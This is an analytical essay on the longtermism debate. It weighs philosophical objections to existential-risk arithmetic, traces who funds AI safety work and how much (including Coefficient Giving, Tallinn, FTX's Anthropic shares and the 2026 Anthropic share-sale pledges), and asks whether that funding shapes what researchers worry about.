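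Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on prevention "even if future generations do not matter at all". Starting from published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they estimate a chance of 17% or more that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will kill at least 5 billion people this century. This gives the average American about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They also conclude that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would remove almost as much existential risk as a strongly longtermist policy.

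Other advocates do appeal to the future. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the effective altruist career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes survival the first priority because a civilisation that survives can still solve its other problems. This reason includes people not yet alive, but it does not depend on there being 10^58 of them or on tiny probabilities. MacAskill doubts that people who take the long term into account and people who don't will agree on what is best to do. He wrote to Alexander that even if they agree now, more money or new evidence could easily change that.

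Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows that counting only existing people can favour launching superintelligence despite a high risk of extinction. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the chance would have to be below about a third. When he allows for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, but it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

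In 2003, Bostrom counted future people and would have accepted a delay of 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Brennan is therefore wrong to say that philosophy "doesn't really enter into" the disagreement about which dangers to prioritize. Bostrom has since written, in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he would not argue that the existing-people view is correct, only that it may be part of a better one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, responded in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent. MacAskill anticipated in 2022 that people who hear how much AI could do for them, and who give no special weight to the future, might decide that the benefits are worth the risk and become accelerationists. If the critics persuaded everyone to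 drop longtermism, some people would lose their main reason for wanting AI to be built slowly.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Even philosophers who favor expected value reasoning dislike its implications when there is a tiny chance of a vast benefit, a problem they call "fanaticism". Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

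Greaves and MacAskill have two replies. The first draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a series of gambles in which each step makes winning very slightly less likely and the prize much larger. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must at some step turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a minute drop in the odds, which also seems unreasonable. The second reply is that the odds are not so small. People wear a helmet to avoid the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and $1 billion spent on AI safety may avert catastrophe with a probability ten times as high. This argument works for governments and the largest foundations, but less well for somebody who gives $10,000, whose share of that probability is about one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill admit that the individual case is less clear.

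A second dispute is about whether it is a loss if people never come to exist. Many people think it isn't, since nobody is there to miss out. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so extinction is bad because of the people it kills and not because of the generations that never follow. Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI could also make the future worse without leaving it empty. A dictator might use it to make a regime permanent, or a superintelligence might fill space with conscious machines whose lives go badly. Improving the lives of a large population that will exist anyway is good on most views. This reply supports work on AI as a longtermist cause, but it relies on a different danger from extinction, which is what the public argument is mostly about. The claim that extinction would be astronomically bad still depends on the disputed premise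 that it is a loss if future people never exist.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. The first mistake he identifies is in how they treat risk that accumulates over time. To reach even 10^14 lives, humanity has to survive ten thousand centuries. If the chance of extinction is 10% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only nine more. Eliminating this century's risk completely would raise that to ten, a gain of about ten billion lives. The gain would be one century at any constant rate of risk. Ten billion is a great many lives, but it is roughly the number of people alive today and far fewer than 10^24.

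An astronomical figure depends on the assumption that the danger falls to almost nothing after the present crisis. Some writers on existential risk expect this and call the present a "time of perils". A safe superintelligence might bring it about by protecting humanity from other threats. But this is a further prediction, and the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the more the case depends on it.

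*Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a podcast interview with Thorstad, raises another difficulty, which is whether to estimate future numbers from what the universe could hold or from ordinary demographic projections. The choice matters because the two can differ greatly. Greaves and MacAskill note that some demographers' work has led writers to conjecture that the population will peak around 2100 and then decline indefinitely. They reply that the largest scenarios dominate an expected value even when they are unlikely. Giving a 1% chance to a trillion people a century for 100 million years makes the expected number of future people a hundred times their Earthbound estimate. The reply is mathematically correct, but it makes the result depend on improbable futures, which brings back the worry about fanaticism.

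### Whether the arithmetic licenses harm

Torres's most serious charge is that longtermism could turn violent, as utopian movements have in the past, because any means could seem justified if the end is paradise. The history of those movements helped turn Torres against longtermism.

Brennan replies that Torres treats thought experiments as plans. Moral philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases, and longtermists generally regard arguments for killing people to gain a tiny reduction in risk as paradoxes to solve. Effective altruists use the phrase "getting off the crazy train" for refusing to follow an argument all the way to its conclusion. Brennan defends this well by pointing out that people reason badly, so anyone who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right. Greaves and MacAskill add that prohibitions on serious wrongs may be absolute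 or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good; France, for example, could have become a democracy without the Terror.

These replies answer the claim that longtermism requires atrocities, but they are less reassuring about people who believe in it imperfectly. Brennan concedes that nobody can name a principled point at which to stop following the argument. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that when enough is at stake, one ought to choose a nearly best option even if that means overriding lesser moral constraints and personal freedoms. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, finds strong grounds for rejecting the principle that high stakes make such considerations insignificant. Karri Heikkinen argues that Greaves and MacAskill have not shown a further group of moral views to be clearly mistaken, namely those on which tiny benefits to a huge number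 of people cannot add up to outweigh a large harm to one.

There is little evidence so far that longtermists have acted on the dangerous version. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran a cryptocurrency exchange, committed an enormous fraud, but Brennan says the movement universally condemned it. Torres also objects to Yudkowsky's proposal for a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing advanced AI, including nuclear powers. Brennan answers that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that the moratorium Torres favours would also need to be enforced. Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone now alive, so his argument does not depend on a utopia or on future people.

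### Whether it implies neglect

Neglect is a more plausible consequence than violence. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that the ideology lets Musk regard racial discrimination in his factory as a small concern compared with the fate of humanity. Greaves and MacAskill say that money spent helping present people could do many times more good elsewhere, and that much of what society prioritises would change if it accepted their view. They do not say that present people matter less or that helping them does little good, but a person who went without a bednet because the money was spent elsewhere would be just as badly off.

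Brennan answers that longtermism rearranges priorities without replacing them, and that large effective altruist funders take the best opportunities in several causes rather than putting everything into the largest one. But this only works if returns diminish quickly enough. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI safety spending would have to become about 40 trillion times less effective before bednets were the better buy, and even on their smallest estimate the factor is 4,000. Diminishing returns may account for a factor of 4,000 but hardly for one of 40 trillion. Alexander's more convincing explanation is that donors who give to other causes are usually giving some weight to each of their moral views, as in a parliament, rather than following one calculation wherever it leads.

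Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots". Combined with other plausible claims, it implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley therefore want governments to use cost-benefit analysis instead. Torres is right about strong longtermism when people use it without limits and with very large numbers. The criticism does not apply to weak longtermism or to people who fear that AI will kill them. It also does not apply to a donor who funds both bednets and AI safety, because that donor is not choosing by arithmetic alone.

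## Who pays for AI safety work, and how much

The largest effective altruist funder pays for both bednets and AI safety, and it publishes what it spends on each. Most other sums in this dispute are harder to compare, because people use the word "funding" for different transactions. A grant is a gift for some purpose. An endowment is capital that an organisation keeps and spends over many years. An investment buys shares, which the buyer hopes to sell for more. Longtermist donors have put money into AI organisations in all three ways, and the total depends heavily on which of them one counts.

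### The largest donor

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The organisation that advises them on grants was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time that the organisation had directed more than $4 billion of the couple's money. A year later, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the organisation's total since 2014 at more than $8 billion. That is a large gap for one year, so the two figures probably count different things.

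Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown quickly. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures include security work and field-building, which is spending on fellowships, courses, student groups and careers to enlarge a research field.

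Some of the commitments cover several years, so the annual figures overstate what researchers spend in a year. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads. The three commitments total almost $300 million.

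Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* cites a LessWrong overview that puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 AI safety spending at about $64 million, well under half of the funder's own figure. The gap may come mostly from different definitions of AI safety spending. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports $46 million for technical AI safety research in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the letter uses the same categories as the funder's 2024 figure, nearly three-quarters of that year's money went to security and field-building.

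Until recently, AI safety was a small part of Coefficient Giving's budget. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* quotes an analysis of giving up to 2024 in which AI safety received $336 million out of $2.8 billion, about 12%. In 2025, Coefficient directed just over $1 billion in total, about a third of it to AI safety.

In July 2026 Coefficient also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective health programmes in poor countries, from $175 million to $1 billion. AI safety and GiveWell's programmes are therefore each due to receive about $1 billion in 2026. These figures exclude Coefficient's other work on global health, farm animals and biosecurity.

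The increase in health funding may end sooner than the increase in AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the health money as a one-off surge, which will nearly double what it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Coefficient Giving is doing this mainly because it expects many new donors in the coming years, and it wants to fill gaps now and help charities grow enough to use the later money. It warns that this later money depends on "some extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) extends the surge to the rest of its health portfolio through 2027. By contrast, Coefficient Giving plans to keep increasing its AI safety funding as long as it finds projects worth backing.

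Within global health, Coefficient compares grants by a common measure. Each grant must do as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or add a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. Until this year the bar was twice as high. To divide money between health and AI, Coefficient relies more on what it calls worldview diversification, which gives each moral outlook a share of the money, as in Alexander's parliament.

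A funder that took Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^24 future lives literally would not have spent 88% of its money on other things. The trend since 2024 is closer to what the critics describe, but Berger attributes it to the pace of AI progress, not the number of future people. He worked for years on global health and was at first sceptical that AI safety was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes that he kept expecting progress to slow down, but it didn't.

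### Tallinn, Buterin, Musk and Thiel

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has supported AI safety work for longer than almost anyone. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called him the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat from AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*, he has given more than $150 million to AI safety since coming under Yudkowsky's influence in 2009. In 2024 he gave $51 million, 86% of it to AI safety.

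Tallinn also invests in the companies he worries about. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Longterm Wiki estimates that his shares are now worth $2 billion to $6 billion or more. This is a rough guess, but even the low end is over ten times what he has given to AI safety.

The largest single gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave joke tokens called shiba inu to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Politico reported the gift as worth $665 million, which is presumably what the tokens were worth on paper when he gave them. Buterin expected the institute to get between $10 million and $25 million for them, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), but it sold them for roughly $500 million. The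 institute can draw on the money for years, so in practice the gift works as an endowment.

Elon Musk and Peter Thiel put money into the companies at the start of the AI race. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that both had funded DeepMind. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic closes $30B round at $350B valuation* (2026) reports that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, made an early investment of $2.5 million, and that when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in 2014, Founders Fund owned more of it than all the founders and employees combined. The source is a digest of a technology talk show, so the ownership claim needs better evidence.

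OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2015, its founders announced $1 billion in pledges from backers including Musk and Thiel. In March 2024, after Musk sued it, OpenAI said that he had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Donations therefore seem to have reached only about a seventh of the amount pledged.

Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. This grant supports the critics' case better than many larger sums because it was both a safety grant and company funding. Open Philanthropy gave it to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and OpenAI was building AGI.

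### Bankman-Fried's shares in Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried bought shares and also gave grants through the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of his cryptocurrency exchange. Crary (2023), a critique of longtermism in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, lists $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million for Longview Philanthropy and about $7 million for fellowships, prizes and similar purposes. MacAskill had advised the fund and was affiliated with these organisations, and Crary reports that journalists have cited such ties when criticising longtermism for enriching itself. The sums were commitments, and FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

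His investment in Anthropic was much larger. FTX and its sister firm, Alameda, put in $500 million in 2021, according to Cryptonewz (2024), which reproduces a CoinDesk report on the bankruptcy filings. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives Anthropic's valuation at the time as $3.4 billion, so $500 million would have bought about 15% of the company. By January 2024 the stake had shrunk to 7.84%, which is consistent with Anthropic issuing shares to new investors.

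FTX's bankruptcy estate then arranged to sell most of its Anthropic shares for $884 million. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, the largest buyer was a firm associated with Mubadala, which is tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. That firm took nearly $500 million worth. The trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. Because Bankman-Fried had bought shares in Anthropic rather than donating to it, the estate had an asset to sell, and the profit went towards repaying FTX's customers and creditors.

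In July 2023 Gebru told the Truthdig audience that billionaires in the bundle had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic, and that "most of their money came from Sam Bankman-Fried". The second claim was true a year earlier. When Anthropic announced the round that included his investment, in April 2022, he had supplied roughly 70% of the $700 million or so it had raised. By July 2023 it had also raised $450 million in a round led by Spark Capital and a reported $300 million from Google, which reduced his share to about a third.

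Gebru's sentence is ambiguous. If "their money" means the money that came from billionaires in the bundle, the sentence was still true in 2023. But she went on to say that Bankman-Fried "gives all this money to Anthropic", which is wrong on either reading.

Anthropic's later money came mostly from ordinary investors. Google owns 14% of the company but has no votes and no board seat, according to court filings that the *New York Times* obtained and the technology blogger Gruber (2026) quotes. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a round led by four investment firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). Bankman-Fried's $500 million equals less than 1% of that amount.

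### Testing "tens of billions"

The main sums, in rough order of date, are these.

| Year | From | To | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Founders Fund (Thiel) | DeepMind | $2.5 million | Investment in building AGI |
| From 2015 | Musk | OpenAI | Under $45 million | Donation to a nonprofit building AGI |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Grant to reduce AI risk |
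| 2021 | Buterin | Future of Life Institute | $665 million on paper, about $500 million in cash | Gift, in effect an endowment |
| 2021 | Tallinn and others | Anthropic | $124 million | Investment |
| 2021 | FTX and Alameda | Anthropic | $500 million | Investment |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Effective altruist organisations | About $36 million | Grants committed |
| 2024 | Tallinn | Mostly AI safety | $51 million | Grants |
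| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | AI safety | $168 million | Grants committed |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | AI safety | $351 million | Grants committed |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | AI safety | Over $1 billion expected | Grants committed |

According to Jaiswal's summary of the joint paper, eight current and former billionaires "have contributed tens of billions of dollars to the TESCREAL bundle". The grants and investments above add up to much less. A total could include only AI safety grants, or everything these donors gave away, including money for malaria and farm animals.

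| What one counts | To the end of 2024 | To late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and gifts for AI safety | About $1 billion | About $2.3 billion |
| All giving by Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin in these records | About $3.5 billion | Nearly $9 billion |
| The same, plus the early investments in Anthropic | About $4 billion | A little over $9 billion |

These totals are rough. They use the outside estimate of Open Philanthropy's giving up to 2024, count all of Buterin's gift as AI safety money, and include some money that other donors gave on Coefficient's advice. They leave out smaller donors and any unpublished grants. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on public grants in the same field and says its author does not know the total of non-public grants.

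*Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile piece from Pirate Wires, suggests that the gaps are not enormous. It counts $1.25 billion from six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism in 2025, most of it from Coefficient, which directed over $1 billion that year. Unpublished grants would have to be several times larger than the published ones to bring the 2024 total into the tens of billions.

Another way to reach the critics' figure is to count the money donors have promised. In 2021 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, but much of this was the paper wealth of Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, which was lost the next year.

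The other way is to count everything the eight men have put into AI businesses, including Musk's company xAI and the investments of Andreessen's venture capital firm. This could well bring the total into the tens of billions. But the "bundle" would then include a large part of the AI industry, and the total would no longer be evidence that an ideology is paying for AGI, since people who only want a profit invest in the same companies.

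### The Anthropic fortune

The sums promised in 2026 are far larger than any in these tables. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Much of the new wealth belongs to people who say they will give it away. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of money.

- Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which was worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Anthropic owns the fund and has not said when it will start paying out.
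- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and at $95 a share the company would add about $53 billion in matching shares. It gives three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for one to newer staff.
- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

At the 23 November price of $87.64, these add up to roughly $260 billion, about a hundred times the total of all the AI safety grants in the table above.

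Hardly any of this money has reached a charity yet. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. Most employees cannot sell the bulk of their shares until spring, and some founders' shares are locked up for up to a year. Money from shares that employees put in a donor-advised fund may take even longer to reach charities, because these charitable accounts have no deadline for paying out.

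The amounts also change from week to week. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the latest private share price, but less than a month later the same pledge was worth $112 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The billion dollars promised to OpenAI in 2015 supports his point.

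It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that Anthropic's founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism. But Anthropic plans to keep its safety research in-house and use the fund for other giving. It mentions helping with AI's effects on jobs, which it has already committed $200 million to study and address. Its other recent gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, starting with a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme.

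OpenAI has a comparable pool. Its nonprofit foundation has an endowment of 26% of the company, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion in October. The foundation also controls the company, because it appoints OpenAI's board.

This new wealth means that by 2026 most of the money flows from the AI companies to the donors. The critics describe the reverse, with rich believers paying for the companies, and some did so in the early years of DeepMind and Anthropic. Even Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their shares, which Longterm Wiki values at $500 million, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by about half since the end of 2023, though it did not attribute the increase to AI shares.

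The people who fund warnings about AI increasingly have fortunes that depend on an AI company's success. This is a stronger reason for suspicion than the amounts given before 2024, and it applies whether or not the donors share an ideology such as longtermism.

### Present harms, AI safety and the industry

Work on present harms also has wealthy supporters, mostly older American foundations. In November 2023 ten of them, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, announced more than $200 million, with no common timetable, for AI work in the public interest, such as protecting rights and workers. In October 2025 MacArthur and the Omidyar Network led another group of ten foundations in launching Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on subjects including democracy, education, work, culture and security.

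The second commitment averages about $100 million a year. Coefficient alone expects to commit ten times that to AI safety in 2026. The difference was much smaller when the critics first made their argument. Open Philanthropy's $168 million for AI safety in 2024 was less than the foundations had promised a few months earlier, although their promise covered an unspecified period. Gebru's complaint about who has the money therefore fits 2026 better than 2023.

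The ten-to-one ratio exaggerates the gap because it leaves out a good deal of money for present harms. Universities and governments pay for research on discrimination and privacy, and civil rights groups work on AI from their general budgets. Anthropic's $200 million for the labour market is as much as the whole foundation commitment of 2023, though critics might not welcome it. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient, an AI safety donor, for $10 million to $30 million of work on the risks and benefits of AI for people in poorer countries. However, the foundations' totals include money for education and culture, some of which doesn't address harm. The gap is probably real, but nobody has measured it well.

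Commercial spending on AI is far larger than AI safety funding. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). This is about 300 times Coefficient's expected AI safety commitments and 3,000 times Humanity AI's annual funding, and it excludes what the companies pay from their profits. Anthropic raised more than $146 billion from its May funding round and November share sale, over 60 times the total of all AI safety grants in the table.

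If every longtermist donor stopped giving, the AI companies would lose little of their funding, so critics who want to explain why the race continues have to look mainly at investors, lenders and customers. But for researchers outside the companies, a billion dollars from one funder can be a large part of all the money available.

### Whether early money counted for more

Berger argues that a small sum can matter a great deal to AI safety if it comes when nobody else is paying. Open Philanthropy began funding the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Very few philanthropists were interested then, and the field was so small that Berger and his colleagues mainly paid for training and young research centres.

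His best example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to its forerunner, a side project of students connected with Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows and was run without permanent full-time staff. The programme now takes cohorts of around 100 several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Some make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at the largest AI companies and at government institutes.

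Berger has an interest in this account, since he is describing his own organisation's record and, as he discloses, his wife works at MATS. He also chose a success with hindsight. He says that a shortage of talent and clear strategy held the field back at first, so more money then might have achieved little. Even so, it is hard to see who else would have funded the field. The evidence that early grants built much of the field is fairly strong. It supports the critics as much as Berger, since both say that a few donors created the field, though they disagree about whether that was good.

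The effect of early money on the companies is harder to judge. When DeepMind began in 2010, few investors would have backed a firm whose stated aim was AGI, so Thiel's $2.5 million may have mattered far more than its size suggests. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money Anthropic raised before investors saw from ChatGPT how much a language model could earn. The fact that his shares had attracted buyers from Abu Dhabi to Wall Street by 2024 is poor evidence that those buyers would have invested $500 million in 2021. Anthropic would probably have found other investors eventually, but it might have started with fewer computers and a weaker model, which would have put it at a disadvantage against its competitors.

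These early payments are the best financial evidence for the critics' claim that people in the bundle helped start the race to AGI. Musk and Tallinn publicly warned about AI while funding companies that were building it, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million on safety grounds. The claim that such donors keep the race going has much less support, because almost all the money now comes from elsewhere.

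## Whether funding shapes what AI researchers worry about

Gebru's claim that researchers adopt longtermist donors' worries for the money is plausible, at least outside AI companies, but hard to test. If a field becomes more worried after a donor arrives, the donor may have changed people's minds or funded people who were already worried.

### From a student group to a job

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) begins with an imaginary undergraduate who studies computer science at an American university and is interested in the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums, decides to make a career of reducing the risks from AI, and ends up at a company that builds language models.

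Longtermist donors have funded something at most of these steps. Many people start with career advice from 80,000 Hours, which ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are and runs a job board to match. In its 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours as the effective altruist resource with the most influence on their careers, while 7% chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. The survey included only users who chose to answer.

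Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support* (2024) records a grant of $441,000 for student workshops on the risks of AI and biotechnology. The team that makes such grants used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Open Philanthropy described the team's main purpose as finding and supporting people who could become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees".

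*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes the training a promising student might take. Donors paid for online courses, some of whose students lacked the usual prerequisites, and for fellowships, conferences and training programmes such as MATS. When the field was new, it had no degree programmes or recognised qualifications, so funders had to choose people without the normal signs of credibility and relied on their own judgement more than they would have in an established science. Campos and Schiff write that the money allowed Open Philanthropy "to express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

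The path leads to jobs in companies, research institutes and government. Jacob Metcalf, who studies AI at the research organisation Data & Society, calls this arrangement a "funnel". He says in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asks how many other worldviews this crowds out.

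By 2026 the path into AI safety research no longer depended on longtermists alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends MATS and a similar programme called SPAR for a first project with a mentor. It also lists institutes and four funders, one of which is the British government's AI Security Institute.

Open Philanthropy itself collected some of the best data on which steps matter. In autumn 2020 it surveyed 217 people, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average, and that 9% had heard of them by 16. The survey also asked what had most increased the good they expected to do. Of the credit respondents gave to the 34 items listed, 60–70% went to organisations, 20–30% to books and other writings, and 10–20% to local groups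 and discussion platforms. The student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half of the credit given to groups.

Most of these people had encountered the ideas before they could have applied for a research grant. However, the funder and its advisers chose whom to invite to the survey, and they looked for people with especially promising careers. Rose acknowledges that the data mainly cover success stories. A student who went to the same meetings and lost interest would not appear in the data, so the survey cannot show how often the meetings convince people.

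### Ahmed's epistemic community

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed noticed the same small, tightly knit group of people at AI events. In 2022, when Bankman-Fried was giving money away through the FTX Future Fund, she and four colleagues at Princeton set out to learn what so much funding would do for the group. She says in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that they started with the Future Fund's grants to see who did AI safety work, and also examined 80,000 Hours and the community's web forums. She also interviewed members and found most of them very earnest.

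Ahmed and colleagues conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their central claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For instance, a prize competition can produce essays on AI risk and also identify people who are good at writing them. Members then take jobs across industry, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in public debate.

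*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to warn that the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation could lead to an intellectual monoculture. There is some evidence against a monoculture. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many of them held the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected, and more division in the field on important questions than an outsider might think. Ahmed also kept meeting people who wore effective altruist merchandise and said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

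Most academic fields have their own conferences, prizes and job networks. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics or other neighbouring communities in depth, so they cannot say which of these habits are peculiar to AI safety. They also began with grant recipients, which is a sensible way to map a community but cannot show what those people would have believed without the money.

The paper also had less outside scrutiny than usual. It appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper, and the issue's editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Ahmed criticises AI safety researchers for building on forum posts that nobody has peer reviewed. The papers in the special issue were reviewed, but by scholars who largely shared a point of view.

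Ahmed told Hendrix that some Future Fund grants bought computer science professors out of a term's teaching so that they could do research. The professors regarded the money as just another grant, she said, and did not look into the donor's ideology. A professor in this position may spend a term on AI safety without becoming any more afraid of AI. Money can clearly influence what researchers work on, but whether it influences their beliefs is a separate question. Much of Gebru's complaint would stand even if money influenced only their work.

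### Persuasion, selection and growth

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers in some field fear that AI will cause human extinction. A donor then pays for 200 newcomers who share this fear. The proportion of worried researchers rises from 10% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind. I'll call this growth. Donors might instead persuade researchers who were not worried before, or select worried researchers already in the field and make them more prominent.

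To show that funding changes researchers' views, someone would have to survey the same people before and after they received it, and compare them with similar people who received none. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant would be the best comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a small before-and-after survey of people who attended an event at Harvard. A study of funding would need to follow people for years, but fellowship programmes are well placed to run one because they know whom they turned down.

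If funders select researchers who are already worried about AI risk, successful applicants would be more worried than unsuccessful ones when they applied, and the gap would stay about the same afterwards. If funding instead brings more worried newcomers into the field, repeated surveys of the whole field would show their numbers rising while established researchers kept their views.

AI progress could also alarm everyone at once, whoever pays them. Ahmed says that when ChatGPT came out, many sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became very concerned. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bankruptcy can't serve as a clean natural experiment on the effects of funding. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their study would still matter if the community had dissolved by 2023, but the community grew instead. Perhaps the Future Fund's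 money had mattered less than it seemed, or perhaps other donors and ChatGPT made up for its loss.

The evidence for selection is fairly good, though indirect, since the funder openly looked for promising people who shared its concerns. Donors also seem to have favoured some concerns over others. According to Campos and Schiff, influence in the field began to shift in 2015 and 2016 from Yudkowsky's institute towards effective altruists who thought that AI would improve more gradually and be easier to make safe. This group favoured technical research in close contact with AI companies, and Open Philanthropy became the main funder. Ahmed says that people who want to stop AI development altogether are not particularly well funded. If donors have influenced what AI safety researchers fear, they have mostly supported the less pessimistic researchers.

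Successful student groups may work by recruiting a few people rather than by changing opinion around them. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed, even though Harvard's effective altruism group is one of the four that longtermists credit most. The two surveys differ in date and method, so this evidence is only suggestive.

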